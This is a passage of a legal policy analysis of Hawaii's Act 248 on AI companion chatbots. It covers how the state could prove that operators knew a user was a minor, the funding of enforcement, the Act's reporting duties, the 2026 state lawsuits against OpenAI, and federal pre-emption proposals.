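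Support tickets may be the simplest evidence, since courts generally attribute to a company what its employees learn in the course of their work. The company can't defend itself by showing that the agent who read the mother's message never told the engineers. It has a better defense if one employee saw the girl's school, another saw her grade, and nobody put the two together. Then no employee believed that she was a minor, although the company's evidence as a whole might leave no serious doubt. Internal messages rarely identify a particular child, but they can show who had access to the companion's memory and why the company stopped recording certain facts.

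The operator holds nearly all of these records. According to Kelley Drye, the office can subpoena documents, take statements and compel witnesses to appear, although a company can challenge a subpoena in court. The state can also sue before it has seen the internal messages, because its own courts require less detail in a complaint than federal courts do for claims that resemble fraud. But the Act does not require operators to keep any records. If a company routinely deletes conversations after 30 days, only a score or a ticket may survive, unless the company already expected a lawsuit and had a duty to preserve the evidence.

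The office could also easily create evidence of knowledge, because it already collects consumer complaints. If a parent agreed, the office could forward the complaint to the operator with the account's name and the child's age. Once an employee had read a credible complaint, the operator would find it hard to deny being reasonably certain from that day on that the user was a minor.

In some cases the state can avoid having to prove knowledge. If an operator advertises its companion as safe for teenagers when it isn't, the state can sue for deception under section 480-2 instead of Act 248. The state could also argue that the pleading goodbyes are an unfair practice under section 480-2, but the operator would reply that the legislature banned them only for known minors. Subsection (h) helps the state answer that argument, although a court might hesitate to let the state avoid the standard the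 legislature chose.

### The $450,000 request and the annual reports

In March and April, the Office of Consumer Protection asked three committees for $450,000 to hire a technologist, an attorney and an investigator. It told senators that the technologist would evaluate technical evidence and help draft targeted subpoenas. Proving knowledge requires that skill, because a lawyer who requests "age data" might receive only birth dates. A technologist would know to ask for scores, past settings and the companion's stored memories. The attorney general's department also said that both offices would need more money and staff.

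The Act appropriates no money. Legislators could have funded the positions through the state budget instead, so the Act alone does not show whether the office got them. Hawaii can also hire outside lawyers for a large case, as it did in the Plavix litigation, but they are more useful once someone has found a case worth bringing.

The Act's annual reports will not help enforcers find violations of the protections for minors, because they contain nothing on minors or users' ages. From 1 January 2028, each operator must report how many crisis referrals it made in the previous year and describe its protocols on suicide and self-harm. The Act limits the reports to the listed information, so an operator can't add the number of minors it identified. The conference committee also changed who receives the reports, from the Department of Commerce and Consumer Affairs, which includes the Office of Consumer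 Protection, to the Department of Health.

Section 487-5 allows the office to make rules that define unfair or deceptive practices "with specificity". The office could use that power to list the signals of age that an operator should act on, as Colorado has done in its draft rules. A rule could not lower the standard in the Act, but it could give operators and courts examples of reasonable certainty.

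### The OpenAI lawsuits and federal pre-emption

Hawaii was not among the eight states that sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) names them as Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. The states accuse OpenAI of endangering children and misleading consumers about ChatGPT's safety. OpenAI responded that it had introduced protections for younger users, including parental controls and break reminders. *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) reports that the suits followed Meta's $18 billion settlement over children's safety.

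Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska have enacted companion laws with Hawaii's "reasonable certainty" standard, but those laws were not yet in force in September, and the states sued under their general consumer protection laws. The cases are therefore unlikely to clarify what the phrase means. Hawaii could similarly sue under section 480-2 over a general chatbot that Act 248 probably does not cover.

An operator that wants a federal court to strike down part of the Act would be wise to sue before the state does. In 2020 the Ninth Circuit held that federal courts could not interfere with Hawaii's penalty action over the drug Plavix, even though the companies being sued said it violated their First Amendment rights. An operator already facing a similar action would probably have to make its free-speech argument in state court.

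Congress could override the Act, but the president can't do so by order. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and told his advisers to draft a federal law to displace them. The order exempted state child-safety protections from the draft law but not from the court challenges. Six months later, states were increasingly regulating AI anyway, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026).

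Several proposals in Congress would go further than the order:

- A bipartisan House draft from June 2026 would block state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) and GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026). Act 248 regulates a product that companies offer to the public, so it may fall outside that description, though an operator could argue that rules on a companion's replies govern its development.
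- That same month, the White House offered to support federal online safety laws, including age verification, in return for blocking state AI laws, as reported by Stan (2026), in *White House offers to trade state AI preemption*. Such a deal could replace Hawaii's knowledge standard with the age checks its legislature declined to require.
- A Senate draft from September would also override state AI laws, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

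That month, *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (McDaniel, 2026) reported that progress toward a federal law might be slow. If Congress passes one, its exceptions will determine which parts of Act 248 survive. An exception for child safety would probably preserve the duties to known minors, but might not preserve those owed to every user, such as the suicide protocol.
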